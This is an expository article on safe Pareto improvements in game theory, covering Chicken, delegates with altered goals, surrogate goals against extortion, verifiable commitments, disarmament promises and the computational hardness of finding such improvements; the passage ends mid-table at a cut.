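# Safe Pareto improvements through commitments that can be verified after play

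## Background: improving a game without predicting how it will be played

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a strategic situation that leaves every participant at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever they would have done. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced it for principals who send representatives to act for them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) extended it to players who act for themselves and bind themselves with promises that an onlooker can check. The theory applies to any kind of player, but some of the interest in it comes from AI safety. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) proposes SPIs as a protection against catastrophic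 conflict between AI systems that can make credible commitments.

### Why agreeing on an outcome can fail

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each chooses to Dare (drive on) or Swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the game the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's.

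| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the drivers can sign a binding agreement before the race. Both have reason to want one, since each loses 9 in a crash. But if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, so an agreement that satisfies both would need payoffs totaling at least 10. The payoffs in any one cell total at most 6, and a lottery over the cells cannot do better, since an average of totals never exceeds the largest of them. Both drivers would therefore refuse Swerve/Swerve, which gives each of them 3, and a coin flip between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves, which also gives each of them 3 on average.

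The players' stated expectations may not even be sincere. A driver who announces that she will certainly dare is bargaining, and has the same motive to do so whether or not she believes she will get away with it. Asking the players what they expect therefore does not reveal what they would accept.

Game theory cannot settle the matter for the drivers. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three: Dare/Swerve, Swerve/Dare, and one in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. If both drivers expected the third, each would expect a payoff of 8/3, less than the 3 from Swerve/Swerve, so both would sign for Swerve/Swerve. But no accepted rule picks one equilibrium out of several, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection unsolved and arguably unsolvable. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider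 the objection, for a similar game, that the symmetric equilibrium is the natural forecast because the game is symmetric. They reply that games in general may be asymmetric, and that many have no single equilibrium that stands out.

Stronger contracts do not help either. Results known as folk theorems show that players with suitable powers of commitment can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can secure alone. In Chicken, a driver can secure 1 by swerving, so the drivers can sustain payoffs of 5 and 1, 3 and 3, 1 and 5, and everything in between, which is the range they were already disagreeing over.

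An SPI avoids the quarrel because it changes the game and leaves the outcome open. Imagine that the drivers could replace every payoff in Chicken by half its value plus 3:

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −1.5, −1.5 | 5.5, 3.5 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 3.5, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

If the drivers would play this game as they would have played the old one, each gains in every cell. The driver who was sure of getting 5 is now sure of getting 5.5, and her opponent, who is just as sure of the opposite result, also expects 5.5. Both can sign, even though at most one of them is right about what will happen. The numbers are only an illustration, since no cell of the original Chicken totals more than 6 and cells of the new game total as much as 9. A real scheme needs a source for the extra payoff, such as actions that the players would normally ignore or an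 outside party.

The change does not make the result fairer. The player who would have swerved while the other dared still gets the smaller payoff, 3.5 against 5.5. DiGiovanni counts this as an advantage because the players can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or first agreeing on what is fair.

The players do not need probabilities either. Oesterheld and Conitzer have in mind Knightian uncertainty, in which a person cannot say how likely each possibility is. A player may have several models of how the game would go and no view about which is most likely. She can still prefer the new game if it is at least as good for her under every model and better under at least one.

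### The vocabulary

A *normal-form game* consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. Each combination is called an outcome. Chicken has two players with two actions each, so it has four outcomes. The theory assumes that each player's payoffs are on the same scale across games, so a player is better off with 5.5 in a new game than with 5 in the old one. The definition of an SPI does not require comparing one player's payoffs with another's.

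An outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good for every player, and a strict one if it is also better for at least one player. In Chicken, Swerve/Swerve is a strict Pareto improvement on Dare/Dare. It is not a Pareto improvement on Dare/Swerve, because Player 1's payoff would drop from 5 to 3.

An action *strictly dominates* another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defect strictly dominates Cooperate because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector.

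Removing one dominated action can make another action dominated. Suppose Up always gives Player 1 a higher payoff than Down, while Player 2 does best with Left against Up and with Right against Down. Right is not dominated at first, but once Down is removed, Left strictly dominates Right, and only Up/Left remains. The *reduced game* is what remains when there are no dominated actions left to remove, and the order of removal does not affect it. Chicken has no dominated actions, so it is its own reduced game.

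A *positive affine transformation* multiplies a number by a positive constant and then adds a constant, so v becomes mv + b, with m greater than zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, 1.8v + 32, is an example. It changes the temperature readings but not which of two days was hotter.

Two games are *isomorphic* if we can pair off each player's actions in the first with her actions in the second so that her payoffs in the second are a positive affine transformation of her payoffs in the first. If φ is the pairing and a is an outcome of the first game, then u′ᵢ(φ(a)) = mᵢuᵢ(a) + bᵢ for every player i, where the constants mᵢ > 0 and bᵢ may differ between players. Chicken and its improved version are isomorphic, with m = ½ and b = 3 for both drivers. Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not, because isomorphism preserves dominance and only the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominated action.

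### Two assumptions and what follows from them

The improved Chicken is safe only if the drivers would play it as they would have played the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld derive this similarity in play from two assumptions that they adopt, essentially unchanged, from the earlier work on delegation.

The first assumption is that players do not choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action does not change how they play. By applying this assumption repeatedly, an analyst can replace any game with its reduced game.

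The second assumption is that if two games are isomorphic and neither contains a strictly dominated action, the players play them isomorphically, meaning that the outcome of one is the counterpart of the outcome of the other under some isomorphism between them. This is plausible for players who maximise expected payoff, because a positive affine transformation of their payoffs leaves their preferences, best replies and equilibria unchanged. In the improved Chicken, for example, each driver is still indifferent between daring and swerving exactly when the other dares with probability 1/6. Whether real players behave this way is partly an empirical matter.

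To draw conclusions from these assumptions, Sauerberg and Oesterheld model the players as following a rule Π, which nobody needs to know, that assigns an outcome to every game. An *outcome correspondence* between games G and G′ is a claim that if playing G would lead to outcome a, then playing G′ would lead to some outcome in the set Φ(a). This set may contain one outcome, several, or none. If it is empty, the claim means that a will not occur in G.

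Such claims can be chained, as *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) does with three versions of Chicken. The first version includes an additional action that is strictly dominated by another. The second is the same game without that action, so the first assumption links each remaining outcome to itself. The third is isomorphic to the second, with every payoff x changed to 2x + 4, so the second assumption links the outcomes of those two games. If the players would have crashed in the first game, they would therefore crash in the third, and likewise for the other outcomes. Every outcome of the third game is strictly better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the first, so a third party choosing which game they play could pick the third without any view on who would swerve. A correspondence from G to G′ can also be reversed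 to give one from G′ to G, and any two games have a trivial correspondence that links every outcome of one to all outcomes of the other.

In these terms, G′ is an SPI on G if some correspondence from G to G′ holds under which every outcome that may follow in G′ is at least as good for everyone as the outcome it replaces, and if the assumptions allow at least one case in which somebody strictly gains. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a different definition. It studies players who submit computer programs to act for them, and defines an SPI as a transformation of those programs that makes nobody worse off, whatever the original programs were. This guarantee applies to a change in strategies and need not come from comparing two games.

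### The two forms of SPI

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show in a lemma that, with only these two assumptions, SPIs take just two forms. Most of their later results depend on this lemma. Both forms concern the reduced games, because nothing else matters under the first assumption.

In a *simple SPI*, every outcome of the new reduced game is at least as good for every player as every outcome of the old one. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows a simple SPI because its reduced game contains only mutual defection, worth 2 to each player, and a binding agreement to cooperate is worth 3 to each. In Chicken, a simple SPI would need an outcome worth at least 5 to both drivers, which is the impossible agreement described earlier.

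In an *isomorphism SPI*, the new reduced game is isomorphic to the old one, and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome in the old one. It need not be as good as the old game's other outcomes. For example, a driver gets 3.5 in one cell of the improved Chicken, which is less than the 5 she gets in a cell of the original that does not correspond to it.

Both forms are safe. For a simple SPI, the trivial correspondence is enough to show this, because every outcome of the new game is at least as good as every outcome of the old one. Simple SPIs are the less demanding form because they don't need the second assumption. For an isomorphism SPI, the first assumption links each game to its reduced game, and the second links the two reduced games.

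Two games can have more than one isomorphism between them. For example, suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they do not. A copy of this game matches the original whether left is paired with left or with right. The second assumption does not determine which pairing the players follow, but the choice makes no difference to payoffs. Every isomorphism maps a player's payoffs linearly, sending her best to her best and her worst to her worst, and these two points determine the line. So if one isomorphism improves on the old game, all of them do. This conclusion requires both players to follow the same isomorphism. Oesterheld and Conitzer state a weaker version of the assumption in their 2025 paper, under which each player may follow a different one, so two drivers who would both have kept left in the first game might choose different sides in the second.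 Chicken has only one isomorphism to its improved version, so the two versions of the assumption agree there.

We still have to rule out other forms of SPI. Suppose first that the reduced games are not isomorphic. Then neither assumption connects them, so any outcome of the old game could be paired with any outcome of the new one. If some player does worse in one of the new outcomes than in one of the old ones, those might be the actual outcomes. The new game is therefore an SPI only if no such pair exists, which makes it a simple SPI.

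Now suppose that the reduced games are isomorphic, but that some outcome has a counterpart that is worse for one of the players. The players might have reached that outcome, in which case the change hurts that player. For example, applying 2x + 4 to the payoffs in the game of Chicken at the start raises 5, 3 and 1 to 14, 10 and 6, but lowers −9 to −14. The new game is isomorphic to the original and three of its four outcomes are much better, but it is not an SPI, because the drivers might have crashed. At this point, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's written proof assumes that the reduced games are not isomorphic and omits the isomorphic case. The argument above covers that case, so the lemma still holds.

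For an isomorphism SPI, mv + b must therefore be at least v for every payoff v that the player can get in the reduced game. This condition is hardest to meet at the payoff that the transformation raises least, which is her highest when m is below 1 and her lowest when m is above 1.

Checking whether one game is a simple SPI on another takes little work, since it only requires comparing each player's worst payoff in the new reduced game with her best in the old. Finding an isomorphism is harder because it requires pairing the games' actions, and two players with ten actions each allow about 13 trillion pairings. A problem is solvable in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, the usual standard for an efficient method. A problem is *NP-complete* if a proposed solution can quickly prove a "yes" answer and if an efficient method for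 this problem would give one for every other problem with that property. Nobody knows such a method. A problem is *graph-isomorphism-complete* if it is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes, a task that most researchers place between the efficiently solvable problems and the NP-complete ones.

Reasoning from correspondences can also be computationally hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, for an arbitrary collection of games and assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. Here, such a proof would be a way of playing all the games that fits the assumptions but leaves some player worse off. They also show that, for a class of assumptions that includes the two above, chaining correspondences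 step by step finds every safe improvement.

### Promises that play can expose

So far we have assumed that the new game is available for the players to choose. In practice, they have to create it by making commitments, and a commitment changes the game only if the other players believe it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider only *ex post verifiable* commitments, which are promises about behaviour where any deviation can be detected after the event by observing how the game was played. For example, onlookers can see whether a driver kept a promise to swerve, but not whether she kept a promise to drive in a spirit of goodwill.

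The reason for the restriction is that promises need enforcement. If both drivers have promised to swerve and one keeps her word, the other gets 5 by daring instead of 3 by swerving. A penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation, but a court can impose one only after establishing that a breach took place. Similarly, a driver's reputation suffers only if people who might deal with her later learn of the breach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cautiously conclude that ex post verifiability seems close to necessary for any outside enforcement. It is not sufficient, because a driver still gains from a breach that everybody sees but nobody punishes.

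Many of the promises studied in the older literature on commitment already fit this definition. For example, a leader may commit to a strategy before the others move, or a player may promise to pay another if a certain outcome occurs. The definition excludes promises about what a player, or someone acting for her, will try to achieve. Different aims can lead to the same move, so an observer who sees only the move may be unable to tell whether such a promise was kept.

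## Delegates with altered goals: a commitment that play does not reveal

The earliest SPIs rely on promises of this excluded kind. In the scheme that Oesterheld and Conitzer presented in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, the players, or principals, send delegates into a game and jointly instruct them to pursue payoffs that differ from the principals' own. The principals delegate because they trust their delegates' judgement more than their own, and they may have no idea how the delegates will play.

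### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without a military force. Demanding with the military (DM) means invading the desert. Refraining with the military (RM) means yielding it but defending the territory the country already has. A country without a military can send only its leader to demand the desert (DL), or it can refrain altogether (RL). If just one country is armed, it invades the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the game these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

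| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. Against an armed opponent, an unarmed country gets −5 and an armed one gets at least −3. Against an unarmed opponent, an armed country gets 5 and an unarmed one gets at most 2. The reduced game is therefore the top-left quarter of the table. It resembles Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

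By default, each parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice in one country and Bob in the other, and tells it to do its best for the country. Alice and Bob will choose between DM and RM, and they may end up at war however clever they are.

The parliaments can instead agree on a different pair of instructions. The commissions may not raise a military, which leaves them DL and RL. They must also treat a clash of two unarmed demands (DL/DL) as worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. The other unarmed outcomes keep their true payoffs. Alice and Bob now face the same numbers as in the reduced game, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. If they play isomorphic games alike, each default outcome has a known replacement:

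| Default outcome | Countries' payoffs | Replacement | Payoffs the delegates pursue | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM/DM | −3, −3 | DL/DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM/RM | 2, 0 | DL/RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM/DM | 0, 2 | RL/DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM/RM | 1, 1 | RL/RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A diplomatic clash now replaces war, which leaves each country 4 better off than war would have. In the other cases, both countries get what they would have got anyway. The expected gain depends on how likely war was. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country's expected payoff is 3/4. Replacing war with the clash raises that to 1. The parliaments don't need to accept this forecast, or any other, to sign.

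Banning the military would not be an SPI without the false payoff. If the commissions pursued the countries' true payoffs, DL would strictly dominate RL, since it yields 1 instead of 0 if the other country demands and 2 instead of 1 if it refrains. Both commissions would then demand, and each country would get 1 for certain, which is worse for a country that would have got 2 by default.

Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could tell Bob to invade and collect 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts that refer to one another, or a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed. For example, each country could order its commission to play the altered game if the other country has given matching orders, and to play DM otherwise. A country that stays out then faces DM and can get at most 0, which is also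 the worst it can get under the agreement, so it has no reason to stay out. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that similar commitments can sustain any SPI in equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold her to.

### When such an SPI exists

The principals can assign their delegates any payoffs, so they can always give the new game the same strategic structure as the old one, but they cannot change what the outcomes are worth to themselves. An isomorphism SPI of this kind therefore exists when we can match each player's actions in the reduced game one-to-one with her actions in a subgame of the full game (the full game with some actions left out), so that every outcome has a counterpart at least as good for everyone by the principals' true payoffs. At least one counterpart must also be strictly better for someone.

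Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that this condition cannot hold if no action in the game is dominated. The counterparts would have to be the same actions in a different order. Reordering them does not change the sum of a player's payoffs over all the cells, so no cell can get better for her without another getting worse. The gains therefore have to come from dominated actions, which the players would normally ignore. Chicken has no such SPI for this reason, and neither would the Demand Game if the countries had only their armed actions.

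A small change to the game can also make the scheme fail. Suppose that Aliceland has another way to invade, with the same payoffs as DM whenever Bobbesia is armed. Both ways of invading survive the removal of dominated actions, so three of Alice's actions need counterparts, but she has only two unarmed actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that their assumptions then yield no useful SPI. They could recover the SPI by also assuming that removing one of two equivalent actions makes no real difference to play.

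Finding an SPI can be hard even when one exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even with two players. The difficulty comes from searching for counterparts, since removing the dominated actions is quick. This search resembles deciding whether a small network occurs inside a larger one, which is also NP-complete. Their proof translates that problem into games whose payoff tables record which points of each network are linked.

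In the Demand Game, each country has two surviving actions and four candidates to match them with, which gives 12 possible assignments per country and 144 in all, few enough to check by hand. If each player had 20 actions and 10 of them survived, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³ assignments. The size of the search depends mostly on the number of surviving actions. If the players have m actions in total and l of them survive, the search takes at most on the order of mˡ steps, which is polynomial in m as long as l stays below a fixed limit.

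### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, before the formal theory was developed, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* addresses agents that threaten to harm others, either to extort something or as part of an escalating conflict. It suggests that a potential victim add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals, as a honeypot for threats.

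Suppose an extortionist demands money from a company's AI agent and threatens to burn down the company's warehouse. The agent may wrongly think he is bluffing and refuse, and he may then burn the warehouse. Suppose instead that the company has built the agent to care as much about an empty shed as about the warehouse. If the extortionist threatens the shed, the agent responds just as it would have to a threat against the warehouse, so it is no harder to extort. But if it refuses and he carries out the threat, the company loses only the shed.

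In the Demand Game, the unarmed clash corresponds to the shed and war to the warehouse. Both countries have to alter their delegates' goals, whereas in the extortion case only the victim does. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player's delegate needs new instructions, and they construct such an SPI for a game between two robots that share a resource.

They argue that if a player who alone can make commitments simply commits to the action that is best for her, the others may retaliate instead of adapting if her commitment forces an unfair result on them. They cite the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often split the sum equally. A unilateral SPI should provoke less resistance, since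 it leaves nobody worse off than the default.

Surrogate goals are also hard to choose, because the surrogate must be attractive enough to draw threats but should not make threatening the agent more profitable than before. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows what carrying out each threat would cost him, for example in reputation. Suppose a threat is worth 3 to an extortionist before this cost, and threatening the shed costs him 2. If threatening the warehouse would cost him only 1, he still prefers the warehouse. If it would cost him 4, he would have left the company alone without the surrogate, but now he gains by threatening the shed. Without knowing which extortionist it will face, the company cannot choose a surrogate that works equally well for both.

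In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) treats credibility as a separate problem. An extortionist has no reason to threaten the shed unless he believes the agent really minds losing it.

### What an observer would have to see

The countries in the Demand Game have the same problem. Anyone can see whether Bobbesia raised a military, but not whether Bob treated an unarmed clash as worth −3. Suppose Bob sends his leader to demand the desert, and let p be the probability he assigns to Alice demanding it too. If he follows the agreed instructions, he expects 2 − 5p from demanding and 1 − p from refraining, so he demands when p is below 1/4. If he follows his country's true payoffs, he demands the desert for any p. If he treats the clash as worth −300, he still demands when p is below 1/301. An observer who sees the demand but does not know p therefore cannot tell which of these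 goals Bob followed.

Bobbesia also has a motive to cheat. Suppose it secretly tells Bob to pursue the country's true payoffs without a military, while Alice keeps to the agreement and demands with probability 1/4. Bob then always demands, and Bobbesia expects ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2 = 1.75, compared with 1 if it had complied. This undetectable breach leaves Aliceland with an expected payoff of 1/4, less than the 3/4 it would have expected with no agreement.

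Watching Bob play many times would not settle which payoffs he is pursuing. If he ever refrains, he is probably not pursuing the true payoffs, since refraining is dominated under them. If he demands 20 times in a row, he may be cheating, but he may also be an honest delegate who expects Alice to back down. To tell the difference, an observer would have to know how an honest Bob plays, and an SPI is meant to let the parties agree without knowing this.

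Contracts help somewhat, because each country could pay its commission according to the altered payoffs and an outsider could check the payments. But the payments determine Bob's goal only if he cares about nothing else. He may be a patriot, or his parliament may have privately promised to make up any bonus he loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases by assuming that delegates have no conflicting incentives of their own.

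To tell whether Bob complied, an observer therefore has to look at how he reached his decision. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this requires a high degree of transparency, which is achievable in some cases. Software is the most promising case. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine software delegates whose goals come from smart contracts, which are publicly verifiable programs that run on a blockchain. If the payoffs appear explicitly in the code, an inspector can check that the entry for DL/DL is −3. She can also run a copy of the program with different values of p to see whether it switches from demanding to refraining at 1/4, which a single round of play would not reveal.

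The inspector still has to make sure that the program she examined is the one that plays, and she has to be able to find its goal. A neural network might not contain a table of payoffs, so she may learn much less from inspecting its internals. The players in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also depend on access to each other's code.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that people who decide for themselves probably can't achieve this kind of transparency. Suppose the two countries' leaders play the Demand Game in person. Each would have to promise to regard an unarmed clash as being as bad as a war, while knowing that it is worth 1 to their country. Neither could check whether the other meant it, and once both had left their armies at home, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did.

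## Disarmament: promising not to use certain actions

If a leader promises not to invade and then invades, everyone can see that she broke her word, whatever her goal was. A promise not to take a particular action therefore avoids the problem of verifying altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a promise *disarmament*, though the actions need not involve weapons.

Disarmament removes the actions the players give up and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. The players keep their own goals, so nobody has to verify a change of goals, but they also cannot invent payoffs. The ban on armies in the Demand Game was a disarmament, but it was safe only in combination with the false payoff for an unarmed clash. When the players only disarm, the remaining actions must already have suitable payoffs.

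### The temptation game

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the game below the Complicated Temptation Game. Player 1 can give in to temptation (T1 or T2) or refrain (R1 or R2). Player 2's C actions protect him if Player 1 gives in, while his F actions leave him exposed.

| | Player 2: C1 | Player 2: C2 | Player 2: F1 | Player 2: F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
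| **Player 1: T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Player 1: R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Both T actions strictly dominate both R actions. Against C1 or C2, Player 1 gets at least 1 from a T action and 0 from an R action. Against F1 or F2, she gets 6 from a T action and at most 5 from an R action. Once the R actions are removed, Player 2 gets at least 1 from a C action and 0 from an F action, so the C actions dominate. The reduced game is the top-left quarter of the table. In it, the players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on, since Player 1 prefers T1/C1 and Player 2 prefers T2/C2.

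Suppose Player 1 promises to play neither T1 nor T2. Against either R action, Player 2 gets 0 from a C action and at least 2 from an F action, so he switches to F1 or F2 without having to promise anything. Play moves to the bottom-right quarter. The table below pairs each default outcome with its natural replacement. The last column is for an altered version of the game, explained below.

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Replacement | Payoffs as printed | Payoffs in the altered game |
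|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1/C1 | 4, 2 | R1/F1 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| T1/C2 | 1, 1 | R1/F2 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T2/C1 | 1, 1 | R2/F1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T2/C2 | 2, 4 | R2/F2 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |

With the printed payoffs, each replacement outcome is better for both players than the outcome it replaces. The disarmament is still not an SPI, because nothing guarantees that players who would have reached T2/C2 will now reach R2/F2. The second assumption would guarantee this if the two quarters were isomorphic, but they are not. Player 1 gets 1 at both T1/C2 and T2/C1, and no transformation of the form mv + b can turn that 1 into 3 in one case and 2 in the other. Pairing the actions differently does not help, since Player 1's lowest payoff occurs twice in the old quarter and only once in the new one. The disarmament is also not a simple SPI, because Player 1 might get 2 when she would otherwise have got 4.

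The mismatch can leave Player 2 worse off. Without the disarmament, Player 1 expects to do better with T2 than with T1 if she thinks Player 2 is more than 75% likely to play C2. After the disarmament, R2 is never better for her than R1. R1 gives her 5 rather than 2 against F1, and both give her 3 against F2. If Player 2 expects her to choose R1 for that reason, he will play F1 and get 3. He would have got 4 if the players had otherwise played T2/C2.

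Surrendering a different set of actions does not produce an SPI in the printed game. A replacement for T1/C1 must be worth at least 4 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2, so it has to be R1/F1 or T1/C1 itself. Similarly, T2/C2 can only be replaced by R2/F2 or left as it is. Keeping T1/C1 and R2/F2 fails because the players would also have to keep T1/F2, where Player 2 gets 0. Keeping R1/F1 and T2/C2 fails because they would also have to keep R1/C2, where both get 0. That leaves the original quarter, which changes nothing, and the bottom-right quarter, which is not isomorphic to it. A simple SPI would need an outcome worth at least 4 to both players, and the game has none.

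Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this game to illustrate a different commitment, which works with the printed payoffs. Player 1 promises to play R1 if she would have played T1, and R2 if she would have played T2. Disarmament also works if we change Player 1's payoff at R1/F2 from 3 to 2. This altered game is ours and does not appear in their paper. The same actions dominate as before, but now both players gain exactly 1 in every row of the table above. The two quarters are isomorphic, with m = 1 and b = 1 for both players, so the disarmament is an SPI. Player 1 again prefers her second action only if she thinks Player 2 is more than 75% likely to choose his.

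She still has an incentive to break her promise. Playing a T action would give her 6 against either F action, a gain of up to 4, so only a penalty larger than 4 would remove that incentive.

The altered example is also fragile. If Player 1's payoff at R1/F2 were 2.01, the quarters would no longer be isomorphic and the proof of safety would fail, although the players might hardly notice the difference. In a two-by-two game, the constants m and b can be chosen to fit two of a player's payoffs, but the other two must match by coincidence, and in larger games more payoffs must match this way.

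### One player's promise or both players'

Only one player disarms in the altered game, and it matters which one. If Player 2 gave up C1 and C2 instead, Player 1 would still play a T action, and he would get 0.

In other games neither player can safely disarm alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the background section, a player who gives up Defect while the other keeps it gets 1 instead of 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore also consider conditional promises, in which each player agrees not to use certain actions but is bound only if the other makes the corresponding commitment. If both players give up Defect this way, they achieve the simple SPI from that section. Onlookers who know what both players promised can still check compliance by watching the players' actions.

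Disarmament can do little when no action is dominated. Giving up any action leaves the players with fewer actions than the reduced game had, so the new game cannot be isomorphic to the old one. Only a simple SPI could work, and it would need an outcome that is at least as good for everyone as any other. Chicken has no such outcome, but the Stag Hunt does. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag, a hunter who hunts hares always gets 3, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Neither action is dominated, but if one hunter promises not to hunt hares, the other does better by joining her, getting 4 instead of 3, and both then receive the highest payoff in the game.

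### Checking a disarmament and finding one

To check whether a particular disarmament is an SPI, the players can quickly remove the dominated actions from the game with and without the disarmament, and test for a simple SPI. Part of the test for an isomorphism SPI is also easy. The players can calculate m and b from each player's highest and lowest payoffs, and check that nobody would lose, before they know how the actions pair off. They then have to decide whether a pairing exists.

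Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this checking problem is graph-isomorphism-complete, even in two-player games where only one player gives up a single action. To show that it is at least as hard as testing whether two games are isomorphic, they take any two games H and H′ and build a larger game that contains both. They scale the payoffs so that any isomorphism between H and H′ would have to leave the payoffs unchanged, then add a small bonus ε to every payoff in the copy of H′. The larger game also has a few extra actions. As long as Player 1 has one of these, x, it dominates the actions she would use in H′, and play stays in the part that contains H. If she gives up x, one of Player 2's extra actions dominates his actions in H. Player 1's own actions in H are then dominated too, and once they are removed, further eliminations leave only the part that contains H′.

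Giving up x therefore replaces H with H′ plus a bonus. The extra actions rule out a simple SPI, so the replacement is safe exactly when H and H′ are isomorphic, in which case everyone gains ε. A quick method for judging single-action disarmaments would thus also give a quick way to test whether any two games are isomorphic, and therefore whether any two networks are.

Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is harder still. The problem is NP-complete, even with two players and promises by only one of them. A "yes" answer is easy to confirm if someone supplies the list of surrendered actions and the pairing between the reduced games. The problem is hard because there are so many possible lists. A player with 30 actions can choose which ones to give up in about a billion ways.

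The proof again combines two games, H and H′, but H′ may now be larger than H. Deciding whether some part of H′ matches H is NP-complete. Sauerberg and Oesterheld put both games inside a temptation game, in which Player 1 can give in to temptation or refrain, and Player 2 can be defensive or permissive. By default she gives in, he is defensive, and they play H. If she gives up every tempting action, he has no reason to defend himself, and they play H′ with a bonus of ε each. However, an isomorphism SPI requires the new game to have the same shape as the old one, so Player 1 may also need to give up some of the actions she would use in H′. Additional actions in the construction ensure that when she drops one of these, Player 2 drops the matching one without having to promise to. She can therefore cut H′ down to any part she likes, and the combined game has an SPI exactly when some part of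 H′ matches H.

A player who disarms alone may care only whether the promise is safe for her. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a promise a "safe u₁ improvement", where u₁ is Player 1's payoff, and prove that it is just as hard to check or find as a safe Pareto improvement. This is because she still has to work out how the other player will respond, even if she ignores his welfare.

The search becomes easier if the players limit how many actions they will give up. With 100 actions between them and a limit of three, there are 166,750 sets to try. In general, a fixed limit of k on m actions leaves at most on the order of mᵏ sets, which is polynomial in m. Each set still requires the check described above, so the problem is again graph-isomorphism-complete. The limit may also exclude the only disarmaments that work. In the game built for the second proof, Player 1 has to give up every tempting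 action, so a search with a lower limit will find nothing.

A small reduced game also makes the search easier, at least when both players can disarm. They can then keep any part of the game by giving up everything else, so they only need to find a part with the same shape as the reduced game and better payoffs. If the reduced game has l actions in total, this takes on the order of mˡ trials, as in the search for delegates' instructions. In the temptation game l is 4, so we could check every possibility by hand.

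### Giving up actions in turns

The conditional promises above bind both players at once. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, studied what players can achieve if they have to disarm one after the other. In their model, two players take turns giving up actions for good. When one of them declines to give up anything more, they play whatever game is left. Their main example adds an action called Painful to a Prisoner's Dilemma:

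| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect | Column: Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Row: Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
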